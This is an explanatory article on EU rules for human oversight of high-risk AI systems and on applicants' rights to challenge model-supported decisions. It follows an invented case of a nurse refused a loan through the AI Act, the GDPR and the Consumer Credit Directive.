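# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems and the right to challenge decisions made with them

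## How a model-supported decision is made and who takes part in it

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a place on a course or a benefit. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past cases rather than following rules written by a programmer. Often a member of staff still makes the decision, with the model's score or recommendation available to them. This is a model-supported decision, and the person it concerns is the affected person.

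The two most relevant European Union laws are the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, which regulates AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data. The AI Act requires that a competent person can understand, question and override the output of any system it classes as high-risk. The European Commission says on its overview page *AI Act* that legislation is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a result, so it can be hard to tell whether a hiring or benefits decision unfairly disadvantaged someone.

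### From the application to the letter

In an invented example, a nurse applies to a bank for €15,000 to repair a roof. The nurse fills in a form about income, rent and dependants, and the bank buys a credit history from a credit agency. EU law limits what the bank may collect. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, the bank must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's financial and economic circumstances, and social networks do not count as an outside source. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention a wider range of data that credit scoring might use, including age, education and place of residence, but they do so to help identify scoring systems, not to permit lenders to use all of it.

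The input is the data about the case that the model actually received, and it may contain much less than the bank's file. The nurse attached a letter about a recent promotion, but the model cannot process it. The input does contain two missed phone bills that belong to another customer with a similar name.

The model's provider, the company that developed it, fitted it to thousands of old loans whose outcomes were already known. The model uses weights derived from those loans to combine the nurse's data and returns an output, an 18% chance that the borrower will default. The European Commission notes that a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A loan officer can ask how close the case was if the output is "18%", but not if it is only "decline".

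To turn an 18% risk into a decision, the bank also needs a cut-off, which is a business choice it can change without touching the model. Suppose the bank earns €1,500 on a loan of this kind when the borrower repays and loses €8,500 when the borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, lending breaks even where (1 − *p*) × 1,500 = *p* × 8,500, which gives *p* = 15%. The bank sets its cut-off there, and the nurse's risk is three percentage points too high. A bank with cheaper funding or better debt recovery could set a higher cut-off and lend at the same 18% risk.

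A loan officer then opens the file. The officer is the reviewer, who considers the model's output before the decision is made and can decide differently. The officer might read the letter about the promotion, ask about the phone bills and approve the loan anyway. Disregarding or reversing the output like this is called an override. In this case, the officer has forty files to clear, sees nothing odd and confirms the refusal.

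The nurse receives a letter saying that the bank has assessed the application and cannot offer the loan. The letter doesn't mention the 18%, the 15% or the phone bills. With the correct payment record, the model would have returned 11% and the nurse would have passed, but the nurse cannot tell this from the letter.

The bank in this story is the deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority. Real arrangements can involve more parties, as in one of the European Commission's examples, where a credit agency runs the scoring system and passes the scores to others, who decide on loans, housing or phone contracts. The system is still high-risk even though the agency that deploys it doesn't make the decision. This could put the loan officer in an awkward position, because the agency holds the input and the officer may receive only the score.

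### The reviewer and the appeal reviewer

People often use "human in the loop" to describe two different jobs. The loan officer acts before there is a decision, while the appeal reviewer has to look at the refusal again if the nurse objects to the letter. The jobs require different information, even when one employee does both.

A reviewer needs to know what the output measures (here the chance of default, not the applicant's honesty) and how far the case lies from the pass mark. They also need to see the model's input beside the rest of the file, or they cannot notice that the promotion letter was never given to the model. Knowing where the model tends to go wrong, for instance with people who have recently changed jobs, helps too. This knowledge is of little use if the officer has two minutes per file, or has to justify every override to a manager but never has to justify agreeing with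 the model. Lawyers call human involvement meaningful when the person has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. Without such involvement, the bank has taken a solely automated decision even if an officer signed it, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions.

The appeal reviewer sees the case later, perhaps months later. By then the credit agency may have corrected its file, and the bank may have replaced the model or changed the pass mark. Running the nurse's current data through the current model would show only whether the nurse qualifies today. To find out what went wrong in the spring, the appeal reviewer needs the input and output from the day of the decision, the model version and pass mark used then, and the loan officer's reasons. Some of this may be kept in a log, a record of events that the system makes automatically during its use. The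 appeal reviewer also needs the nurse's own account of what is wrong, which the loan officer never had.

The law also treats the jobs separately. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, covers people who oversee a system while it is in use. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced on the legal site LawPlayer, lets consumers request human intervention, including a clear explanation, when a lender has assessed their creditworthiness with automated processing. Because the consumer has to ask, this right will typically lead lenders to appoint an appeal reviewer and will do nothing for the loan officer. The right is very new. Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023) gives 20 November 2026 as the date from which member states must apply their national versions of the directive.

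The person reviewing an appeal may also use an AI system. The European Commission's draft guidelines place software for handling complaints about loan decisions outside the high-risk credit category, as long as the software does not itself assess creditworthiness. The Commission regards the complaint as a separate stage. A lender could therefore have to meet all the high-risk duties for its scoring system but none of them for the tool it uses to sort the resulting objections. In asylum, visa and residence cases, by contrast, the high-risk category covers systems that help to examine applications and "associated complaints".

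### What makes a system high-risk

According to the European Commission's page about the guidelines, an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or be such a product itself. It can also be a stand-alone system whose use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Nearly all the decisions that matter here, including the loan, fall under Annex III.

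The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it covers only a closed list of uses. These include software that sorts CVs for recruiters and systems that score exams, assess eligibility for public assistance, or estimate whether a person will reoffend. Classification as high-risk brings duties but does not ban the system.

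The European Commission set out its reading of these lists in draft guidelines, which it published on 19 May 2026 and opened to comment until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Under the draft, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designed and marketed it. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a human will check the results. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be circular to treat a system as low-risk because it has that oversight.

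Systems that do not materially influence the decision can be exempt. A provider can claim the exemption, on its own assessment, for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work. For example, software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders may qualify, but software that marks some of those documents "useful" and others "less useful" does not, because marking them this way involves judging the evidence.

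One of the Commission's examples seems less convincing. It would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the handler reads only the summary, they will decide without whatever it leaves out, and the high-risk requirements will not apply to the system.

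The nurse's bank cannot use the exemption. The Act withholds it from any system that performs profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring fits that description. But the edges of the credit category are still worth knowing:

- Software that only sets the interest rate falls outside it, even when it works from a credit score. A system that combines scoring and pricing falls inside.
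- Loans for holidays do not count as an essential service, so a system solely for those is outside. A system for both holiday loans and ordinary loans is inside.
- Systems mainly for detecting financial fraud are outside, even if their output feeds into the credit assessment.

Of these, the fraud exception seems to matter most for applicants. A false fraud flag could get the nurse's application rejected as surely as a bad score could.

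### How the AI Act and the GDPR divide the work

The AI Act resembles product safety laws, such as those on lifts or toys. The provider must ensure that the system complies before selling it or putting it into service, and the deployer, who uses the system, has further duties. Market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks products, supervise compliance. The rules protect the people affected by the system but mostly give them no role, apart from a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

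The GDPR applies because the bank processes the nurse's personal data, and it would apply equally if the bank used a spreadsheet. It gives the nurse the right to see the data and have errors corrected. When the European Commission proposed the new consumer credit rules, it noted that the GDPR's principles of accuracy, data minimisation and storage limitation already govern the data in creditworthiness assessments.

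The bank scored the nurse on someone else's unpaid phone bills, which is a matter of accuracy under the GDPR that the nurse can raise personally. If the scoring system gave the loan officer no way to see which payments it had counted, that is a design issue and falls under the AI Act. A bank can comply with either law while breaking the other. The AI Act, as amended in 2026, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two narrow provisions on the use of personal data, one for correcting bias and one for supervised testing.

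The details of how the two fit together were still unsettled in mid-2026. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, were drafting joint guidelines on the subject. The GDPR may also change, as amendments were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that summer.

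### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' main reasons were that national authorities were not ready and that the technical standards, which tell providers in practice how to comply, were late. The standards are still late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

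The delay covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems (including Article 14), and the duties of their providers and deployers. It does not affect the GDPR. If the bank refused the nurse credit today, the nurse could rely on data protection law and the new consumer credit rules, but the bank would not yet have to provide the human oversight that the AI Act requires.

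A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that this depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A bank could buy a scoring system in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties if the vendor sold its first copy before December 2027 and has not changed the design since. Lenders periodically refit their scoring models to new data, and the recital does not mention whether refitting counts as a design change that would bring the system under the Act.

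Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. This deadline covers old benefits systems, for example, but old bank systems have no final deadline.

Whatever the date, the nurse's case leaves open what the loan officer must do with the 18% before anyone can fairly call the decision a human one, and what the nurse must know about that figure to show that it was wrong.

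## What the AI Act asks of the reviewer

The loan officer who opened the nurse's file saw a default risk of 18% and a cut-off of 15%. Article 14 of the AI Act places duties on the system's provider and does not tell the officer what to do with those numbers. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things.

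Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight supplements those requirements, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate model by pointing out that a loan officer will look at the results.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

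**Understanding the system.** Point (a) covers understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and being able to monitor its operation and spot anomalies. In the loan officer's case, the model can't read letters and does poorly with people who have just changed jobs. Somebody also has to monitor the totals, because an officer who sees one file at a time won't notice that refusals have doubled since Monday.

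In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a hypothetical system that grants aid to families at risk of social exclusion. The agency says the officials responsible should learn from the system, in ordinary language, how often its predictions of exclusion have been correct and whether it treats similar families alike.

**Staying aware of automation bias.** Point (b) concerns the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a machine's output. The Act singles out systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers, as the bank's scoring model does. It is hard to say what the officer must see here, because awareness is a state of mind. AESIA recommends training and a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong results to test whether its users notice.

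The order in which the reviewer sees the information may also matter. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) warns that a score can make reviewers pay more attention to information that agrees with it. It suggests showing the output only after the reviewer has formed a view. At the bank, the officer would read the form and the promotion letter, record "approve" or "refuse", and only then see the 18%.

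**Interpreting the output.** Under point (c), the officer must be able to interpret the 18% correctly. If the model is well calibrated, about 18 in every 100 applicants with this score default and 82 repay. Using the figures from the nurse's example, the bank would lose an average of €300 on each such loan (0.82 × 1,500 − 0.18 × 8,500). At 11%, the nurse's score with the correct payment record, it would make an average of €400. An officer who knows this will see a fairly close case in which a promotion could well change the decision, whereas one who sees only a red "high risk" label may not bother with the letter.

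AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the input would have changed the output. A line on the screen reading "without the two missed phone bills: 11%" would have led the officer straight to the mistake.

Point (d) lets the reviewer decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An "approve" button is not enough if the bank's payment software blocks every loan with a score above 15%, because the officer's approval then has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". Similarly, the official in a benefits office must be able to grant the aid without waiting for the provider to change the model.

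**Stopping the system.** Point (e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state is less obvious for a scoring system than for a factory robot. It might mean that staff assess new applications manually, but it surely can't mean refusing everyone in the queue. Stopping a system that recalculates benefits each month could leave families without money, so the safe state there may be to keep paying the last correct amount. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow a bank to give the button to a manager, provided that the loan officer can quickly raise the alarm.

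None of the five points in Article 14(4) mentions the input, so the paragraph does not require that a reviewer be able to see it. The Act does define input data among its general terms, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Sterz and colleagues, who noticed this omission, argue that understanding the input can be as crucial as understanding the output.

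For the nurse, this is the most important gap. An officer could know the model's limits, resist automation bias, read the 18% correctly and have a working override, and still have no way of learning that two phone bills belonged to somebody else. Arguably, nobody can "correctly interpret" an output without knowing what went into it. That seems a sensible reading of point (c), but the provider would have to accept it before designing the screen.

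### How the provider and deployer share the duty

The provider chooses the oversight measures before the system goes on sale. Under Article 14(3), it can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a screen that shows the input beside the rest of the file, or specify that the bank, as deployer, should limit the number of files per officer. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

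The provider must also explain the system to the deployer. According to *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), Article 13 requires that the deployer be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and that the instructions for use set out the oversight measures, including the technical ones that help people interpret results. AESIA points to the same article for the information about capacities and limitations that the reviewer needs to meet point (a). If the instructions leave out the system's weakness with recent job changers, the loan officer is unlikely to discover it alone.

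The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms. At the bank, competence would mean knowing about lending, and training would cover this particular model. An officer who needs a manager's signature for every override lacks meaningful authority. Support presumably includes time, though Article 26 does not mention it.

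Under Article 26, the bank must also make sure that the input it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs. It must monitor how the system works and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act. As a financial institution, the bank fulfils the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules it already has under financial services law.

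Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, but Corrêa and colleagues think the Act still leaves too much of the decision-making to the provider. The provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing who will use the system, on whom, or under what pressure, and the Act contains no explicit duty for provider and deployer to work this out together before first use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect experience after the sale, but by then the bank has been refusing people for some time. Corrêa and colleagues worry that the burden will fall on the individual reviewers, who are the weakest link.

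Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and the social environment at work. They argue that "competence, training and support" in Article 26(2) must therefore include awareness of the bias. That seems right, since it would be odd to require the vendor to warn a loan officer about over-reliance while leaving the bank free to set a pace that made it inevitable.

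The split is even harder when a credit agency runs the model and sells the scores to a bank. If the agency is the only deployer, it has to appoint competent overseers on its own premises, but Article 26(2) does not obviously require the bank to train its loan officer or give the officer authority over the score. The bank would also count as a deployer if it used the system "under its authority", the test in the Act's definition.

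### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing a face or other bodily feature with a reference database. A stadium might, for example, compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. The Act separately defines one-to-one verification, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in their own passport.

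When the stadium's system reports a match, staff may not act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act does not specify whether the second person may know what the first concluded. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes both possibilities in general terms. In a sequential check, one person reviews another's decision, while in a parallel check, two people judge the case without knowing each other's view. The word "separately" fits a parallel check better, and a parallel check also protects against the second person simply agreeing with the first.

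The rule has wide exceptions. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception depends on the law, so a police force apparently can't decide for itself that a check by two people is disproportionate. Even where the exception applies, Article 26(10) prohibits law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for instance from recorded footage.

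### What Article 14 leaves out

Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to examine each case. The loan officer must be *able* to override the 18%. An officer who confirms forty refusals without opening an attachment has used none of the five abilities, yet it is hard to say which paragraph the officer or the bank has broken. Article 14(5) supports this reading, because it forbids any decision based on a biometric match until two people have checked that match. The legislators could have required a check in every loan or benefits case too, but they did not.

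The Act also sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch, and no limit on how often they may overturn correct ones.

The Act also doesn't require reviewers to give written reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model, though an employer may well ask for reasons when they disagree. Sterz and colleagues note that people who have to file a report after each override may leave an output alone when they think they would struggle to justify changing it. If the bank requires the officer to write a paragraph to approve the nurse but only click once to refuse, following the model is always easier. If the officer refuses, an appeal reviewer who later opens the file will find no sign of whether the officer considered the promotion letter.

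Some scholars think the text requires more than this. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that point (b) is more than a duty to notify that a warning on the login page could satisfy, though they expect providers will be tempted to treat it that way. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and they argue that this word has no meaning if nobody checks whether the measures reduce over-reliance. On their account, if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed, and a provider could face a substantial fine. Corrêa and colleagues make a related argument that the bank's freedom to organise oversight obliges it to identify and test the tasks it gives to reviewers.

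The argument about "effectively" is convincing for the warning on the login page. It is less convincing for the testing duty, since Article 26(3) mentions only the deployer's freedom and its other legal obligations. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that pushing too hard against automation bias may teach reviewers to distrust the model and overturn correct results, which would harm applicants.

Even if these scholars are entirely right, the resulting duty concerns the oversight scheme as a whole. A regulator could tell the bank that two minutes per file is too little time for oversight, but the nurse could not claim a right under Article 14 to have had the letter read.

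Under Article 14 alone, a benefits office might lawfully save effort by having its staff review only one case in twenty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts that sampling can be practical where there are too many decisions to review, but notes that harm may occur before anyone checks and that errors in the unreviewed cases may stay hidden. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions would still be relevant to the cases that staff did not review.

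### What would make the oversight effective

The Act relies heavily on the word "effectively" but does not define it, so Sterz and colleagues tried to. They start from the purpose of oversight in Article 14(2), which is to reduce risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if they can do something about it, know what to do, are in a fit state to do it and want to do it. The reviewer must meet all four conditions.

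| Condition | What it means | Closest wording in the AI Act | How the loan officer could lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change the system or its effects | Override and stop, Article 14(4)(d) and (e); authority, Article 26(2) | The payment software blocks any loan above the cut-off |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the situation and how to reduce the risk | Understanding and interpretation, Article 14(4)(a) and (c); competence and training, Article 26(2) | The screen shows the 18% but not the phone bills |
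| Self-control | The reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it out | Partly Article 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) | It is the fortieth file of the day and the officer can't concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | Almost none | The officer's bonus depends on clearing files quickly |

Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility, so in their view an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They warn against transferring this directly to legal responsibility. By their definition, if the bank hides the input from its loan officer, the officer is not morally responsible for missing the phone bills, and the bank has to look for the fault in its own arrangements. The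 EDPS likewise warns organisations against using reviewers as scapegoats.

The Act is least helpful for the last row of the table, because it regulates what people do and does little to address why they do it. The loan officer both decides on loans for the bank and oversees the model, and these roles can conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates while also guarding against unfair rankings. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking alone.

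The EDPS builds on these four conditions but emphasises agency where Sterz and colleagues emphasise self-control, with examples such as sleep deprivation and boredom. It stresses that people will not override a system if they fear consequences from their employer, which is probably the more realistic concern for an office worker. The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so a bank can't treat it as a statement of what Article 14 requires. The paper is more useful as a description of what goes wrong. The EDPS calls several assumptions flawed, including that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself, that explanations always improve oversight, and that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the deployer to presume that the process is automated and to organise oversight accordingly.

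The EDPS's practical advice goes well beyond the wording of Article 26(2). It recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, show them real examples of the system's failures during training, and provide guidance on judging cases that have no single correct answer. It also recommends that systems display a confidence level with their results, and that outside auditors regularly check how far reviewers depend on the output.

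The EDPS also defines success differently, calling oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Under this definition, a bank that hired a well-trained officer and provided plenty of time and an excellent screen would still have to measure the effect on outcomes to know whether its oversight was effective.

### How to tell whether a deployer complies

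*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has been told about automation bias and has had training, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, and the bank in the nurse's story would probably pass. Or the organisation can run an experiment in which reviewers work with the system for a while and researchers record which errors they catch and whether they override the outputs they should.

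Suppose the bank plants 50 files containing another customer's debts among the ordinary ones, and its officers catch 20, or 40%. It then changes the screen so that the input appears beside the application, and they catch 35, or 70%. The bank has good evidence that the new screen is better and would struggle to defend keeping the old one. It still doesn't know whether 70% is enough for Article 14, because there is no figure to compare it with. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where X-ray scanners project fictional threats into the images of real bags and show the operator at once whether they missed one.

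Langer and colleagues see several obstacles to such tests. The tests are expensive and need people who can design experiments, whom a small firm may not have. A result from one office may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first, then a test if the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if the auditor accepts a justification the organisation came up with afterwards.

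Planted debts also have the advantage of being plainly wrong, whereas there may be no agreed answer about what is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the best-placed group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. This breaks the provider's promise, but a reviewer may still decide that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind them to the provider's percentage. An auditor counting the reviewer's mistakes would first have to decide whether that judgment was a mistake.

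Proving what happened in a single case is even harder. One refusal can't show that the officer relied too much on the score, since a careful officer might also have refused. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical route for now. An expert could look at the working conditions and at time stamps. A long series of confirmations a few seconds apart would suggest too much reliance on the score.

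Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, comes to a similar conclusion from contract law in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. He describes Article 14 as requiring a capability that a regulator cannot see in the output. A regulator can see procedure, such as an appointment or a training certificate, but Bauer considers that a poor substitute. He adds that the reviewer's capability decays when the system is good, because there is so little to correct.

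### The guidelines and the standard

Deployers have little official guidance on these requirements yet. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and a promise of human review does not change that classification.

Human involvement still has a small role in classification. According to Data Protection Report, how people take part may help a provider show that its system qualifies for an exemption, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. Bauer instead reads the draft to mean that a person who can't in fact overturn the output does not remove a system from the category, which might suggest that a reviewer with a real veto would. The sentence that Data Protection Report quotes from the draft contains no such condition, and *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, traces the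 Commission's position to the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The scoring model at the nurse's bank would remain high-risk even if the loan officer were completely free to ignore the score.

The European Commission stresses that its draft guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran a month longer than planned, until 23 July, and that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. It does not seem to have done so by early December. The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Those could clarify what "necessary support" means for a loan officer, but they also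 seem not to have been published.

The relevant European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as under development in December 2025, and the European Parliament's timeline, updated in October 2026, did not include it among the published standards. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the obligations keep up with the evidence and cover more than the one bias that Article 14 names.

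Even when a standard is finished, complying with it only creates a presumption of compliance with the Act, as Sterz and colleagues explain. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the bank's loan officer could oversee the system effectively, and Article 14 gives the people drafting the standard little guidance for predicting the court's decision.

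## What the affected person may ask for, and how a human reviewer changes it

The nurse's letter refuses the loan without giving a reason. EU law lets a refused applicant ask for several things. The natural order is to find out about the model, get the data, ask for a person to review the decision, ask for an explanation, and finally complain to an authority. These rights come from different laws and have different conditions. The most awkward condition is whether a person really took part in the decision, which the nurse can't tell from the letter.

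### Notice of the model

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that such a system is being used on them. In the European Commission's copy of the text, the duty covers systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", so the bank would have to notify the nurse even though a loan officer made the final choice. The paragraph doesn't set a time for the notice, and a line on the application form might be enough. A recital adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but recitals only guide interpretation.

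Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The notice rules for law enforcement systems come from the separate EU directive on police data.

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26 of the Act, so the bank doesn't owe this notice until 2 December 2027. The new Consumer Credit Directive applies sooner. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer, where applicable, that it used automated processing to assess them, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If the bank sent its letter today in a country that met the November 2026 deadline for applying the directive, the letter would be unlawful because it leaves out required information.

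### Access to the data and the logic

Article 15 of the GDPR contains two rights that are easy to confuse. The first is the right to obtain a copy of one's personal data, along with information such as where the data came from. It applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision. The second, in Article 15(1)(h), is the right to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that Article 22 covers.

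The first right is more useful to the nurse. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), takes the view in draft guidance of April 2026 that the right of access covers derived data, including scores an algorithm has produced. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the organisation must normally answer within one month and can take two more months if the request is complex. The nurse could therefore write to both the bank and the credit agency and receive the 18% score and the payment record. If she then saw two unfamiliar phone bills, she could demand a correction under Article 16.

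The nurse might still not learn the 15% cut-off, because it is a fact about the bank's lending policy, whereas the 18% is personal data. A copy of the personal data alone wouldn't show how close the case was or how much the phone bills counted. For that, the nurse needs information about the logic behind the decision, and AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) ties the right to that information to the conditions in Article 22(1). The GDPR's wording is slightly looser, since it requires the information "at least in those cases", but a bank that wants to keep its cut-off secret will prefer the narrow reading.

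Where the right does apply, the AP's draft asks for a lot. The organisation owes everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data it may use and how much each factor weighs overall. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) sets out what a person can then request about their own case:

- the personal data that served as factors in the decision
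- the essential elements of the algorithm, including the weight of those factors and intermediate results such as scores or categories
- the relationship between the data and the decision

A nurse who received all this would see the phone bills, their weight and the 18% on one page.

The AP also addresses wording, citing an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. PPC Land reports that in one of the AP's examples, a letter gives "FEAT_1_V.0.1" as the reason for a high score, while the improved version tells the applicant that the size of the requested loan mattered most. The AP doesn't consider a mathematical formula sufficient either, relying on the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

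A company can limit an explanation to protect a real trade secret or prevent a demonstrable risk of manipulation. It can't withhold the whole explanation, and it must tell the person that it has left something out and why. If a model is so opaque that no technique can explain its results adequately, the AP expects the organisation to find that out before using the model.

A Finnish case in the draft shows that a specific explanation can reveal what a general description of the lender's method would not. A man whose loan application had been rejected automatically asked why, and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

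The AP intended to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to the programme entry for a workshop on the draft, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. The guidance covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the bank would probably first tell the nurse that a loan officer made the decision.

### Human intervention and the right to contest

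Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit can qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer the safeguards in Article 22(3), which let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a person refused a benefit may have to look for them in national legislation.

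These rights under Article 22 apply only if the decision was solely automated. Suppose three banks use the same model and refuse the same nurse. The first sends its refusals automatically, so the nurse can demand that a person review the decision and can contest it. At the second, an officer reads every file carefully, so Article 22 gives the nurse neither right. At the third, an officer confirms forty refusals without opening an attachment, so the nurse's rights depend on whether that still counts as a solely automated decision.

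This is defensible, because the second bank has already provided what the nurse would have to request from the first, and the GDPR was never meant to create an appeal against every human decision. But the careful officer decided before hearing from the nurse, the only person who knows that the phone bills belong to someone else. The right to express a point of view would have let the nurse explain this, which the officer might not discover even by reading the file carefully. The law treats a good reviewer as a substitute for an appeal reviewer, although the two have different information.

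The third bank is in the worst legal position, if anyone can prove what happened. Its decisions are solely automated despite the officer's signature, so it owes the nurse the Article 22(3) safeguards. If none of the three exceptions applies, the decision itself may also have been unlawful. The nurse therefore benefits from showing that the officer was careless, but the bank holds the evidence. The GDPR requires the bank to demonstrate its own compliance, which should help the nurse before a regulator, but the nurse must first persuade a regulator to take up the case.

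The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a score can itself be the automated decision if it plays a determining role in what the lender does. AlgoSoc still expects many combinations of people and machines to stay outside Article 22, such as fraud detection by a public body, where an algorithm picks out suspects and officials then investigate them.

In its advice on Article 22, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepts that an authority can select cases by automated risk assessment without specific legislation, provided that people then assess, with meaningful intervention, whether the selection should have consequences. The authority must have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and must reassess it periodically. This seems a sensible condition for lawful selection, but it leaves the selected family with an investigation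 and no right under Article 22 to contest the selection that started it.

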